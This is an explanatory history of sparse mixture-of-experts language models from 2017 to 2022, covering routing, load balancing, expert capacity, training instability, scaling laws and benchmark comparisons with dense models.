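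Either penalty was enough to restore the quality of the model, and its exact weight hardly mattered. The load loss was useful because it evened out the work across the hardware. Without balancing, the larger model (first row) did about as well as a balanced model with only 32 experts, which had a perplexity of 39.7, so seven eighths of its experts contributed nothing measurable.

### Restoring the batch

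If a batch has b examples and the router sends each one to k of n experts, each expert receives about kb/n examples. With 1,024 examples, 256 experts and k = 4, that is 16 examples per expert, far too few to use a GPU well. Memory limits how much the batch can be enlarged, because the chip has to store intermediate results for every example until the backward pass.

The solution was to pool batches from many GPUs. Each GPU kept its own copy of the LSTM layers and the router, and ran its own examples through them. The cluster kept only one copy of each expert, with different experts on different GPUs, an arrangement now called expert parallelism. At the expert layer, the GPUs sent each example's vector to the GPUs that held its chosen experts, and received the results back. With 16 GPUs, each expert gets 16 examples from each of 16 batches of 1,024, so its own batch is 256.

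With this arrangement, a developer can double the number of experts by doubling the number of GPUs. The batch per expert, the memory per GPU and the time per step all stay about the same. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion words, and that more hardware should be enough to reach it. But the total batch grows with the cluster, from about 300,000 words in their smaller experiments to 2.5 million in the largest.

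Placing the expert layer above the LSTM increased the batch size by a further factor. An LSTM processes text in order, but the expert layer can run after the LSTM has finished a stretch of text and process all the positions together. This would be impossible with experts inside the LSTM, since each step would depend on the experts' output at the previous step. The team suspected that a model with experts inside the LSTM would be more powerful, but left it for later.

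Pooling adds network traffic, so each expert has to do enough computation to justify the transfer. An expert with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a hidden layer of 1,024 performs 2 × 512 × 1,024 multiplications and moves 1,024 numbers, or 1,024 multiplications per number moved. This ratio always equals the size of the hidden layer. GPUs may need a ratio in the thousands, so experts this small are marginal, and the simple remedy is to make them larger.

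For very large pools of experts, the team split routing into two levels. A first router picked two groups, and a router inside each of those groups picked two experts, so four experts ran in total. The smaller experiments used 16 groups, one for each GPU.

The same arithmetic applies when serving a sparse model to users. In Patel's interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer called it a misconception that a server can avoid reading the weights of unused experts. A server handles many requests at once, so it reads every expert's weights and sends a small part of the batch through each expert.

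### What the experts bought

The first tests used a public benchmark of about 829 million words of news. All the models in the main comparison did roughly 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word, not counting the output layer. The dense models included a single wide feed-forward block, a deep one, and stacks of LSTMs. The second tests used 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection, with the same compute per word. Perplexities on the two collections are not comparable.

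| Experts in the layer (4 run) | Perplexity, public benchmark | Perplexity, Google News, after 10 billion words | Perplexity, Google News, after 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 44.7 to 46.1 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 32 | 39.7 | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 34.6 | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | not tested | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| 65,536 | not tested | 38.2 | 28.9 |
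| 131,072 | not tested | 39.8 | 29.2 |

On the public benchmark, 4,096 experts lowered perplexity by 24% with almost no change in compute. On the larger collection, 65,536 experts lowered it by 39%. The two right-hand columns show that the gap between the dense model and the best sparse ones widened as training went on, which supports the earlier complaint about small datasets. About nine tenths of the total improvement came from the step from no experts to 4,096, and the rest came from the increase to 65,536.

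At 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, the results got worse. Shazeer and colleagues suggested too much sparsity as a possible cause. With a batch of 2.5 million words, each expert saw only about 76 words per step. The GPUs also ran at less than half the efficiency they had with 65,536 experts, probably because the team had not enlarged the batch along with the cluster.

The dense baseline in these tests had only 8.4 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables. On the Google News text, it did slightly worse than a table of five-word sequence counts (47.0 against 45.3). A 39% improvement over a model this small doesn't show how much experts would improve the best dense model a laboratory could afford.

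A different pair of models gives better evidence on that point. At a realistic scale and with about the same compute, the experts still gave a clear advantage. The best published model for the public benchmark was an LSTM that used 151 million operations per word and had a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes through the data and 30.6 after a hundred. A sparse model with 143 million operations per word reached 28.0 after ten passes. It trained for 47 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 59 hours for the LSTM.

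The 4-billion-parameter model that used the least computation matched the LSTM's result after ten passes through the training data, with 6% of the operations. It trained for 15 hours on 16 GPUs, about an eighth of the LSTM's GPU time. GPU time fell less than the operation count partly because the count omits the output layer and partly because the sparse model ran less efficiently. The low-compute sparse models with 32 or more experts ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion operations per second on each GPU, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for the dense baselines. The sparse model with 143 million operations per word, whose experts had hidden layers eight times as large, was faster than all of these at 1.56 trillion. The chip's theoretical maximum was 4.29 trillion.

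For translation, the team modified GNMT, the neural system Google had recently built for its translation service. They removed most of its LSTM layers and added two expert layers with up to 2,048 experts each. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| Test | GNMT | GNMT with experts |
|---|---|---|
| English to French, public test | 39.22 | 40.56 |
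| English to German, public test | 24.91 | 26.03 |
| English to French, Google's production data | 35.56 | 36.57 |
| Operations per word, approximately | 214 million | 85 million |
| Total parameters | 278 million | 8.7 billion |

On the production data, the sparse model trained for one day on 64 GPUs, while GNMT had trained for six days on 96. The team also trained one sparse model on twelve language pairs together, and it beat the dense multilingual version of GNMT on eleven of them. It did worse on English to Korean, which the team attributed to heavy repetition of the few Korean examples in the training data.

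Some experts specialized in recognizable ways. In the translation model, one handled the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central role", and another handled words for speed. In the interview, Shazeer remembered the experts as easy to interpret and mentioned one that received words for cylindrical objects.

### The transformer arrives

Shazeer and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences. In a blog post that January, *Learning with huge memory*, Shmyrev (2017) took the paper as support for systems with a very large memory and a moderate number of computing cores. The paper's design was different, because each new group of experts needed another GPU to hold it.

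Google's researchers soon reused the layer. In June 2017, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, in *One Model To Learn Them All*, trained a single network on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. The network combined convolutions and attention with two expert layers of 240 experts each. On English-to-French translation, removing the experts lowered accuracy in predicting the next token from 76% to 74%, while removing attention instead lowered it to 72%. The complete system scored 30.5 BLEU on that task, far below the record of 40.5, although the team had done little tuning.

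Shazeer and six others from that group also co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the eight-author transformer paper that appeared the same month. It included the 2017 mixture among its baselines, and its dense model outperformed the mixture.

| | Sparse recurrent model | Large dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (BLEU) | 26.03 | 28.4 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 40.56 | 41.8 |
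| Training compute, English to German (FLOPs) | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training compute, English to French (FLOPs) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

For English-to-French translation, the transformer used about a fifth of the sparse model's compute. It trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, while the sparse model had trained for six days on 64 older ones. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that conditional computation had improved both efficiency and quality, but they were working on a different problem. Recurrent networks have to process a text in order, which limits how much of the work can run in parallel, and adding experts between the recurrent layers doesn't remove that limit.

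In the summer of 2017, the dense transformer performed better than the recurrent model with experts, took less compute to train and was simpler. This isn't evidence against experts themselves, because the transformer replaced the recurrent layers around them, and experts could still go in its feed-forward blocks.

### Experts in the library, dense models in the paper

Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) introduced *Mesh-TensorFlow*, a programming language for splitting a network's matrices across many chips. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022) credits this library with bringing experts into the transformer in place of its feed-forward layers, and *Switch Transformers* traces a simpler, single balancing loss to the same 2018 work. However, the 2018 paper reports language and translation results only for dense models.

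The largest model had 4.9 billion parameters and trained in 13 hours on 512 cores of Google's own chips. It set a record on the public news benchmark with a perplexity of 24.0, or 23.5 after an adjustment. A dense transformer with 0.67 billion parameters reached 26.8, already better than the 28.0 of the best sparse model from 2017, which stored roughly nine times as many parameters.

The comparison seems to favor the sparse model when measured by compute. Because it was dense, the 0.67-billion-parameter model did about four times as much arithmetic per token as the sparse model, which used 143 million operations. The dense transformer closest to the sparse model in compute had 0.14 billion parameters and a perplexity of 35.0, though the match is rough because the sparse model's figure leaves out its output layer. The 2017 layer still seems to have used compute more efficiently than a dense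 transformer did, even though it sat inside an older kind of network. The 2018 paper gave the older model's parameter count but not its compute, which made sparsity look inefficient in its table.

### Why the layer did not spread

Two later papers, both co-written by members of the 2017 team, give reasons for the lull. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) says follow-on research was "relatively dormant" because researchers concentrated on the transformer itself, until new sparse systems from Google in 2020 and 2021 revived it. *Switch Transformers* attributes the lull to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. That paper was presenting remedies for these three problems, so its authors had reason to stress them. The 2017 paper reported no instability in its experiments, so that complaint probably reflects what happened when Google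 later put experts into much larger transformers.

The layer was complex to implement. Because of quirks in Google's infrastructure, some of the translation models ran faster if every expert received exactly the same number of examples. The team wrote a second router for these models, which picked the best examples for each expert instead of the best experts for each example. That method needs a large batch to choose from, which may not be available after training, so they also had to train a threshold for each expert to use then. To fit a billion parameters on each GPU, they rewrote part of the optimizer and recomputed the experts' hidden layers during the backward pass.

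The cost of hardware is probably another reason, although this is an inference from the experiments and neither paper says so. The sparse models were trained on 16 to 128 GPUs, and the method depends on a large cluster to keep each expert's batch full. A university group with eight GPUs could reproduce the transformer's best translation result but not the sparse one. It would also have had little reason to try, because between 2017 and 2019 the strongest published evidence for experts still came from recurrent networks, which the field was abandoning.

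A lack of code is a weaker explanation, because Google had made an implementation public. Rau adapted it for PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, in *Sparsely-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Layers*. *Optimizing Mixture of Experts using Dynamic Recompilations* (2022) dates Rau's version to 2019, a year before Google's next large sparse model.

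## Google's sparse transformers, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, overlapping teams at Google built a series of large transformers with experts in their feed-forward blocks. These models gave the first convincing results for experts in transformers, which had displaced the type of network used in the 2017 model. The papers on these models also reported failed training runs, and pretraining gains that shrank or disappeared when the models were tested on specific tasks.

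### GShard and 100 languages

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters. They replaced every other feed-forward block with an MoE layer of 2,048 experts, and each token used at most two experts per layer. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the paper on a later Google model, reports that a token used about 1.5 billion of the GShard model's parameters, or 0.25%. The software that made this practical is also called GShard. An engineer marks how to split a few important matrices, and a compiler determines how to divide the rest of the computation among thousands of chips.

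The model translated 100 languages into English and learned from 13 billion example pairs, most of them in a few major languages. Languages with little data benefit from sharing a model with the others, but those with plenty of data do worse if the shared model has too few parameters. Adding experts provides the parameters they need. The table compares several sparse models with dense ones and gives the compute used in core-years. A core-year is one core of a TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks, running for a year.

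| Model | Parameters | Average BLEU | TPU core-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate dense models | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 | 29 |
| One dense model, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 36.9 | 235.5 |
| 128 experts per MoE layer, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 512 experts per MoE layer, 36 layers | 150 billion | 43.7 | 15.5 |
| 2,048 experts per MoE layer, 36 layers | 600 billion | 44.3 | 22.4 |

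The largest sparse model trained in four days on 2,048 cores, while the single dense model took six weeks on the same number. That tenfold gap overstates what sparsity saved. Both models processed about a trillion tokens, and the dense one used only about one and a half times as many parameters per token, so most of the gap probably comes from how fully each system used its chips. The dense model ran as a pipeline, with different layers on different chips, which tends to leave some chips idle.

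Adding experts brought diminishing returns. In the 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts per layer added 3.3 BLEU, and going from 512 to 2,048 added 1.3. The 96-layer dense model beat the smallest sparse model on the languages with the least data, although the two models' average scores were almost equal. Communication also took up a larger share of the time as experts were added. With 128 experts, sending tokens to the experts and back took 16% of the time spent in an MoE layer and its neighboring transformer layer, and this rose to 36% with 2,048.

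Lepikhin and colleagues also tried training a model with a trillion parameters, using a less precise number format to save time and memory. They could train it only with "careful and manual diagnostics", ran into numerical problems, and left the results out of the paper.

### One expert per token

Fedus and colleagues simplified the router in 2021 by sending each token to a single expert. The 2017 router could not have learned this way, because it discarded the losing experts before applying the softmax. The Switch Transformer applies the softmax to all the scores first and then keeps the highest probability:

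y = pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where i is the expert with the highest score

If four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first expert runs, and the layer multiplies its output by 0.64. If increasing that multiplier would lower the loss, training raises the first expert's score relative to the other three. The router therefore gets a usable gradient, but the gradient contains no information about how well another expert would have handled the token.

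Sending each token to one expert instead of two halves the number of tokens each expert needs room for and reduces the data exchanged between chips. In a test with 128 experts, the fastest model using one expert per token took 62.8 hours to reach a set loss, while the fastest using two took 68.7. When both had generous room for tokens, the version using two was slightly faster. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, repeated the comparison at eight times the training scale and found that using a second expert lowered the loss by 0.004, about a twentieth of the gain from tripling the size of a dense model. They went back to recommending two experts per token, although the choice made little difference to quality.

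### Expert capacity and dropped tokens

A program for TPUs has to declare the size of every matrix in advance, but the router decides only during the run how many tokens each expert receives. Engineers therefore reserve a fixed number of slots per expert:

expert capacity = (tokens per batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

A capacity factor of 1 lets each expert take exactly an even share of the tokens, and a higher factor leaves spare room. If an expert receives too few tokens, the chip fills the empty slots with padding and wastes computation on them. If it receives too many, the extra tokens skip the experts. A transformer's residual connections add each block's input to its output, so these tokens continue to the next layer with their vectors unchanged. They are called dropped tokens, which is slightly misleading because they stay in the text and miss only one feed-forward step.

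Suppose a batch has 16 tokens and the layer has four experts. Each expert gets four tokens if the batch is balanced, but in an unbalanced batch the first expert might get ten and the others two each.

| Capacity factor | Slots per expert | Balanced batch | Unbalanced batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | none dropped, no empty slots | 6 dropped, 6 empty slots |
| 1.25 | 5 | none dropped, 4 empty slots | 5 dropped, 9 empty slots |
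| 2.0 | 8 | none dropped, 16 empty slots | 2 dropped, 18 empty slots |

Adding capacity is an inefficient way to handle a badly unbalanced batch. Even with twice as many slots, two tokens don't get one, and more than half of the slots are empty.

In the Switch experiments, the router usually balanced the load well enough that less than 1% of tokens overflowed. Fedus and colleagues also tried sending overflowing tokens to their second-choice expert, which prevented nearly all drops but brought no measurable benefit. Zoph and colleagues later found that models could drop 10 to 15% of tokens during fine-tuning without a material loss of quality.

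### The simplified balancing loss

To keep the batches balanced, the Switch Transformer adds one penalty to the training loss in place of the two from 2017:

balancing loss = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability it assigns to expert i across the batch. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

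Lepikhin and colleagues derived this form from the sum of the squared fractions, Σ fᵢ², which is lowest when all experts get equal shares. But fᵢ comes from counting tokens, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced one fᵢ in each square with the average probability the router assigns to that expert, which changes smoothly with the router's scores.

In the balanced batch above, every fᵢ is 0.25. If every Pᵢ is also 0.25, the sum is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and multiplying by N gives 1. With the paper's α of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01. In the unbalanced batch, the fractions are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. If the average probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the sum is 0.40 and the penalty is 0.016. If the router sent every token to one expert with near certainty, the penalty would be about 0.04.

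The penalty's gradient with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ, which is 0.025 for the busy expert and 0.005 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the busy expert's probability down hardest, and the others rise because the probabilities add up to 1. The factor N keeps the penalty for a balanced batch at α, however many experts the layer has. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01 because it balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main loss.

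### Up to seven times faster

The dense baseline was T5, a family of Google transformers. T5 models are pretrained to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned on examples of a particular task. A Switch model with 64 experts and the same operations per token as T5-Base (223 million parameters) reached the same quality in a seventh of the time on the same 32 TPU cores. It was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Switch models with only two experts still outperformed the dense baseline, and a multilingual version improved on its dense counterpart in all 101 languages.

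The largest model, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts in every MoE layer. Du and colleagues counted about 1.5 billion parameters used per token, or 0.1% of the total. Switch-C reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters. Its loss after 250,000 steps was 1.096, nearly the same as T5-XXL's 1.095 after 500,000 steps. Each step also took about a seventh of the operations, so Switch-C needed about a fourteenth of the arithmetic. The speedup was only fourfold apparently because overhead, such as moving tokens between chips, offset much of that saving.

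A model with a trillion parameters is also awkward to deploy. The team used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, to compress sparse models into a dense model the size of T5-Base. When the sparse model had 3.8 billion parameters, the dense model kept about 30% of its advantage.

### Rounding errors and unstable runs

Most large models do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is faster than float32 but rounds more coarsely. A 32-expert Switch model trained entirely in bfloat16 diverged, meaning its loss shot up and did not recover.

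| Number format | Loss early in training | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| float32 throughout | 1.718 | 1,160 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 3.780 (diverged) | 1,390 |
| float32 in the router, bfloat16 elsewhere | 1.716 | 1,390 |

The router is sensitive to rounding because its softmax exponentiates the scores, so a small error can cause a large change in weight. Zoph and colleagues give the example of ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. The highest score should get a weight of 0.142, but bfloat16 rounds 128.5 to 128, which lowers the weight to 0.091. The remedy in the third row adds almost no overhead, because the router is tiny and converts its results back to bfloat16 before chips exchange them. Fedus and colleagues also started training from smaller random weights, which made early training much more consistent from run to run.

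These measures were not enough for Switch-XXL, a model with 395 billion parameters and the same compute per token as T5-XXL. Its training was sometimes unstable, and the team stopped it before the full million steps. Switch-C, with four times as many parameters but about a seventh of the compute per token, showed no instability. The instability therefore seems to have come with greater compute per token, and it had not appeared in smaller experiments.

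### Lower loss, weaker answers

SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests that require some reasoning. At equal compute per token, the sparse models at first scored higher on it than dense models, but their lead shrank as the models grew, and eventually the dense models scored higher.

| Size | Dense T5 | Switch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75.1 | 79.5 | +4.4 |
| Large | 82.7 | 84.7 | +2.0 |
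| XXL | 89.3 | 87.5 | −1.8 |

The last row is an imperfect comparison because Switch-XXL had trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL, and the XXL scores come from a different portion of the benchmark. But Switch-XXL already had the best pretraining loss reported on that text, so less training doesn't fully explain its lower score.

Switch-C and the smaller Switch-XXL had similar pretraining losses, but on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6. Fedus and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning quality depended on parameters and compute per token in some "poorly understood" way. On TriviaQA, a trivia test with no passage to consult, a large Switch model answered 47.5% of questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for T5-XXL. Extra experts seemed to improve a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning, and Abnar and colleagues found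 a similar pattern with reading comprehension in 2025.

The Switch paper ends with a set of questions and answers, including one on why sparse models were not already widely used. It answers that interest had been "stymied by the massive success of scaling dense models", a success it attributes partly to dense models and hardware having adapted to each other. Only then does it list technical problems, such as complexity and instability. The success of dense models would have held back adoption even if sparse models had worked perfectly, because a laboratory whose dense models keep improving has little reason to take on a new source of failure.

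### GLaM and the comparison with GPT-3

By late 2021 many researchers were more interested in models that needed no fine-tuning. GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a task from a description and a few examples in its input. Du and colleagues built GLaM, a sparse model of this kind with 1.2 trillion parameters. Every other layer had 64 experts, two of which processed each token, so the model used 96.6 billion parameters (8%) per token. Du and colleagues compared GLaM with GPT-3 on 29 language tasks.

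| | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with no examples | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Average score with one example | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Average score with a few examples | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| Operations per token | 350 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 600 billion |
| Training energy | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh |

The GLaM paper's headline result was that training the model took about a third of the energy used to train GPT-3. The saving came from newer chips and better software, which the paper lists among the causes, and not from sparsity. GLaM did half as much arithmetic per token but trained on twice as many tokens, so the total was about the same.

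An earlier checkpoint better shows what sparsity contributed. After training on 280 billion tokens, GLaM matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's scores, using 213 MWh of energy and about half as much computation as GPT-3. That halving isn't due to sparsity alone, because the models were trained on different text. The GLaM team had filtered its web pages for quality, and its tests on a smaller model showed that filtering consistently improved results.

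Du and colleagues also trained dense models on the same data, which removed that problem. The sparse models outperformed dense models that used similar compute per token, although on language-understanding tasks they did so only at larger sizes. These results were strong evidence that experts could improve a general-purpose language model.

Training still needed supervision. The team skipped any update whose gradients contained invalid numbers and restarted from an earlier checkpoint after a large jump in the loss. The paper also warns that a sparse model needs more chips to hold its parameters, which makes it expensive to serve when few people use it.

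### Stabilizing the router

Zoph and colleagues tried to fix the two weaknesses of the Switch models. Instability was hard to study because small models are rarely unstable and large ones are too expensive to train repeatedly. They chose a 32-expert model of intermediate size and trained it on multilingual text because such text made instability more common. Two of its six runs were unstable. They then tested a range of remedies, training the model three times with each.

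| Change | Stable runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 1.755 |
| Random noise in the router's input | 3 of 3 | 1.777 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 3 of 3 | 1.822 |
| Simpler feed-forward blocks | 3 of 3 | 1.849 |
| Tight limit on the size of each update | 3 of 3 | 4.206 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | 1.741 |

Every remedy stabilized the model, but only the router z-loss did so without making it worse. It is another penalty, which averages the following quantity over all tokens:

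(log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))²

Here xⱼ is the router's score for expert j. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the logarithm is 2.44 and its square is about 6. Adding 100 to all four scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged but raises the penalty to about 10,500. The z-loss therefore discourages large scores without favoring any expert. Small scores matter because rounding gets coarser as numbers grow. Values in bfloat16 are 1/64 apart near 2 but 1/2 apart near 100. Computing the router in float32 had reduced this problem, but not enough for the largest models. Cutting off large scores wouldn't help, because the rounding errors have already happened by then. The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 0.001.

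Three stable runs are weak evidence by themselves. If two runs in three are stable anyway, three in a row will be stable by chance about 30% of the time. But later work supports the finding. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open sparse model, compared training with and without the z-loss and found that the z-loss reduced spikes and lowered the loss, but slowed training by about 2%.

### Why fine-tuning had disappointed

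Zoph and colleagues suspected that overfitting caused the weak fine-tuning results. They fine-tuned a sparse and a dense model of equal compute on two SuperGLUE tasks, one with 250 training examples and one with more than 100,000. The sparse model learned the training examples faster on both tasks. On new examples, it did better than the dense model on the large task but worse on the small one, which is consistent with overfitting.

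They also found that researchers had probably been fine-tuning sparse models badly. Sparse models did best with small batches and high learning rates (larger adjustments per step), while dense models did best with nearly the opposite. At the dense model's best settings, both models scored 85.1 on SuperGLUE, so a team that reused those settings for the sparse model would have seen no benefit from the experts. The sparse model scored 86.9 at its own best settings.

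The final model, ST-MoE-32B, had 269 billion parameters and used about the same compute per token as a dense model with 32 billion. It set a record of 91.2 on SuperGLUE, just above the previous best of 90.9, and scored 74.7 on a test of adversarial reasoning questions where the record had been 53.4. On SQuAD it fell short of the older T5-XXL, with 90.8 against 91.3. These records don't show how much sparsity helped, because ST-MoE-32B did about three times as much arithmetic per token as T5-XXL. The smaller pair of models gives a fairer test because they used equal compute. The sparse one beat the dense one on every task in a broad set except the two smallest, which had 250 and 259 training examples.

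The new model was also much less sparse than its predecessors. The table's active parameter counts for Switch-XXL and ST-MoE-32B are approximate, based on dense models with the same compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | Experts per MoE layer | Experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% | 2,048 | 2 |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% | 2,048 | 1 |
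| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 11 billion | 3% | 64 | 1 |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% | 64 | 2 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 269 billion | 32 billion | 12% | 64 | 2 |

Zoph and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the Switch paper, said they wanted to temper its "over-exuberance for scale". They had found that a model with far fewer parameters and more computation per token learned better and was easier to deploy. By early 2022 Google had workable answers to the problems its researchers had reported a year before. But PaLM, the flagship language model it announced that April, was dense.

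## Scaling studies that predicted a shrinking advantage, and their correction

While Google was building its sparse transformers, researchers at Meta and DeepMind asked whether experts would still help as models grew. Meta's study appeared in December 2021 and DeepMind's in February 2022. In both, sparse models beat dense ones at every size, but the margin shrank as the models got larger. The DeepMind group extended the trend and calculated the size at which experts would stop helping.

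### Meta's comparison at equal compute

In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained six dense models and four sparse ones, each on 300 billion tokens. Each sparse model had the same depth and width as a dense one, but every other layer had 512 experts, two of which processed each token. Training a sparse model took about 20 to 30% more compute than training its dense counterpart.

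To compare dense and sparse models, the researchers calculated a speedup factor, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given score divided by the compute a sparse model needs. On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, the factor was 8 to 16. On the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text, it was 2 to 4, and it fell with scale, from about 4 when the dense model had used 2 to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to about 2 at 30 × 10²¹. On a set of mathematics problems, unlike anything in the training data, the largest sparse model barely beat its dense counterpart (a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66).

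Test scores showed the same narrowing. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks without examples in the prompt, and the sparse model's lead on three of those tasks with examples.

| Dense model | Sparse model, total parameters | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Lead, no examples | Lead, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 15 billion | 53.6 | 62.4 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 355 million | 52 billion | 60.4 | 68.2 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
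| 1.3 billion | 207 billion | 66.8 | 70.7 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 72.2 | 75.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

A shrinking lead in points is weak evidence by itself, since every model gains fewer points per doubling of compute as scores rise. The falling speedup factor is stronger evidence because it measures compute. Still, when given no examples, the largest sparse model scored higher than a dense model with 13 billion parameters that used about one and a half times as much compute.

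Fine-tuning worked badly for the sparse models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the 207-billion-parameter sparse model scored 70.5 before fine-tuning and 42.2 after it, while the dense model of the same shape rose from 58.4 to 74.1. Artetxe and colleagues had fine-tuned the sparse models exactly as they did the dense ones. Zoph and colleagues soon found that sparse models need different settings, so the choice of settings probably caused at least part of the failure.

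The researchers warned that they had tested only one sparse design and had not varied the number of experts. The fixed training length may also have affected the results. With two of 512 experts running for each token, each expert was trained on about 1.2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. An expert had about 4.7 million weights in the smallest sparse model and 134 million in the largest, so the number of training tokens per weight fell from about 250 to about nine.

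### DeepMind's 168 models

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, wanted a formula to predict a sparse model's loss from its size and number of experts. They trained dense models of six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each size they also trained sparse versions using three routing methods, doubling the number of experts from 2 up to 512. That made 168 models, the largest with about 200 billion parameters in total.

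The first routing method, S-BASE, uses a learned router and then adjusts its choices so that every expert gets a nearly equal share of the tokens. The second, RL-R, trains the router with REINFORCE, the reinforcement-learning method from the 2013 work on conditional computation. The third, HASH, has no learned router. It picks an expert by dividing the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and taking the remainder. S-BASE performed best at every size, followed by RL-R.

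For dense models, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the logarithm of the loss falls along a straight line as the logarithm of the size grows. The simplest extension to experts adds a second straight line:

log L = a log N + b log E + d

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters each token uses, E is the number of experts, and the logarithms are to base 10. The formula implies that going from one expert to 64 lowers the loss by the same percentage in a small model and a large one. It mispredicted some losses by more than 0.2, mostly by predicting losses that were too low for large models with many experts. When the researchers fitted the expert exponent b separately for each model size, the value for S-BASE was −0.035 at 15 million parameters and −0.019 at 1.3 billion. With those exponents, 64 experts lower the loss by about 14% in the smallest model and 8% in the largest.

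The researchers therefore added a term that lets the two effects interact:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Collecting the terms that contain log E gives (b + c log N) log E, so the exponent for experts is now b + c log N. The fitted b is negative, which means experts lower the loss, and c is positive, which means they lower it less in larger models. Each tenfold increase in N adds c to the exponent. Experts stop helping when the exponent reaches zero, at

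log N = −b/c

For S-BASE, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so log N is 12 at the cut-off, or a trillion (10¹²) parameters used per token.

Those values come from a refined law, in which an adjusted count replaces E because the benefit of experts flattens at both ends of the range. For S-BASE, the adjusted count is 1.8 for a dense model and 54 for 64 experts, and it cannot exceed 314. The next table applies the refined law to 64 experts. Its last column gives the paper's effective parameter count, which is the size of the dense model that would have the same loss.

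| Parameters used per token | Exponent for experts | Change in loss with 64 experts | Equivalent dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −0.036 | −11.4% | 460 million |
| 1 billion | −0.027 | −8.7% | 3.1 billion |
| 10 billion | −0.018 | −5.9% | 21 billion |
| 100 billion | −0.009 | −3.0% | 146 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0 | none | 1 trillion |

Only the first two rows lie within the range of model sizes the researchers trained. The equivalence also depends on the evaluation text. For a model that used 110 million parameters per token and had 32 experts, the effective parameter count was 370 million on the main validation text, 535 million on the Pile and 284 million on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

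### The cut-offs and the advice

The paper's own cut-offs come from unrounded coefficients and differ from what the published, rounded ones give.

| Routing method | b | c | Cut-off from rounded coefficients | Cut-off in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | −0.108 | 0.009 | 1,000 billion | 937 billion |
| RL-R | −0.126 | 0.012 | 32 billion | 85 billion |
| HASH | −0.136 | 0.012 | 215 billion | 83 billion |

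Rounding alone could explain the differences. If c for RL-R were 0.0115 instead of 0.012, the cut-off would move from 32 billion to about 90 billion. The cut-off is too sensitive to small changes in c to give much guidance about where experts stop helping.

Because the adjusted expert count has a ceiling, the law also implies that no sparse model below the cut-off size can outperform a dense model of that size, however many experts it has. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was already larger than the cut-offs for RL-R and HASH, but the S-BASE cut-off was more than five times GPT-3's size.

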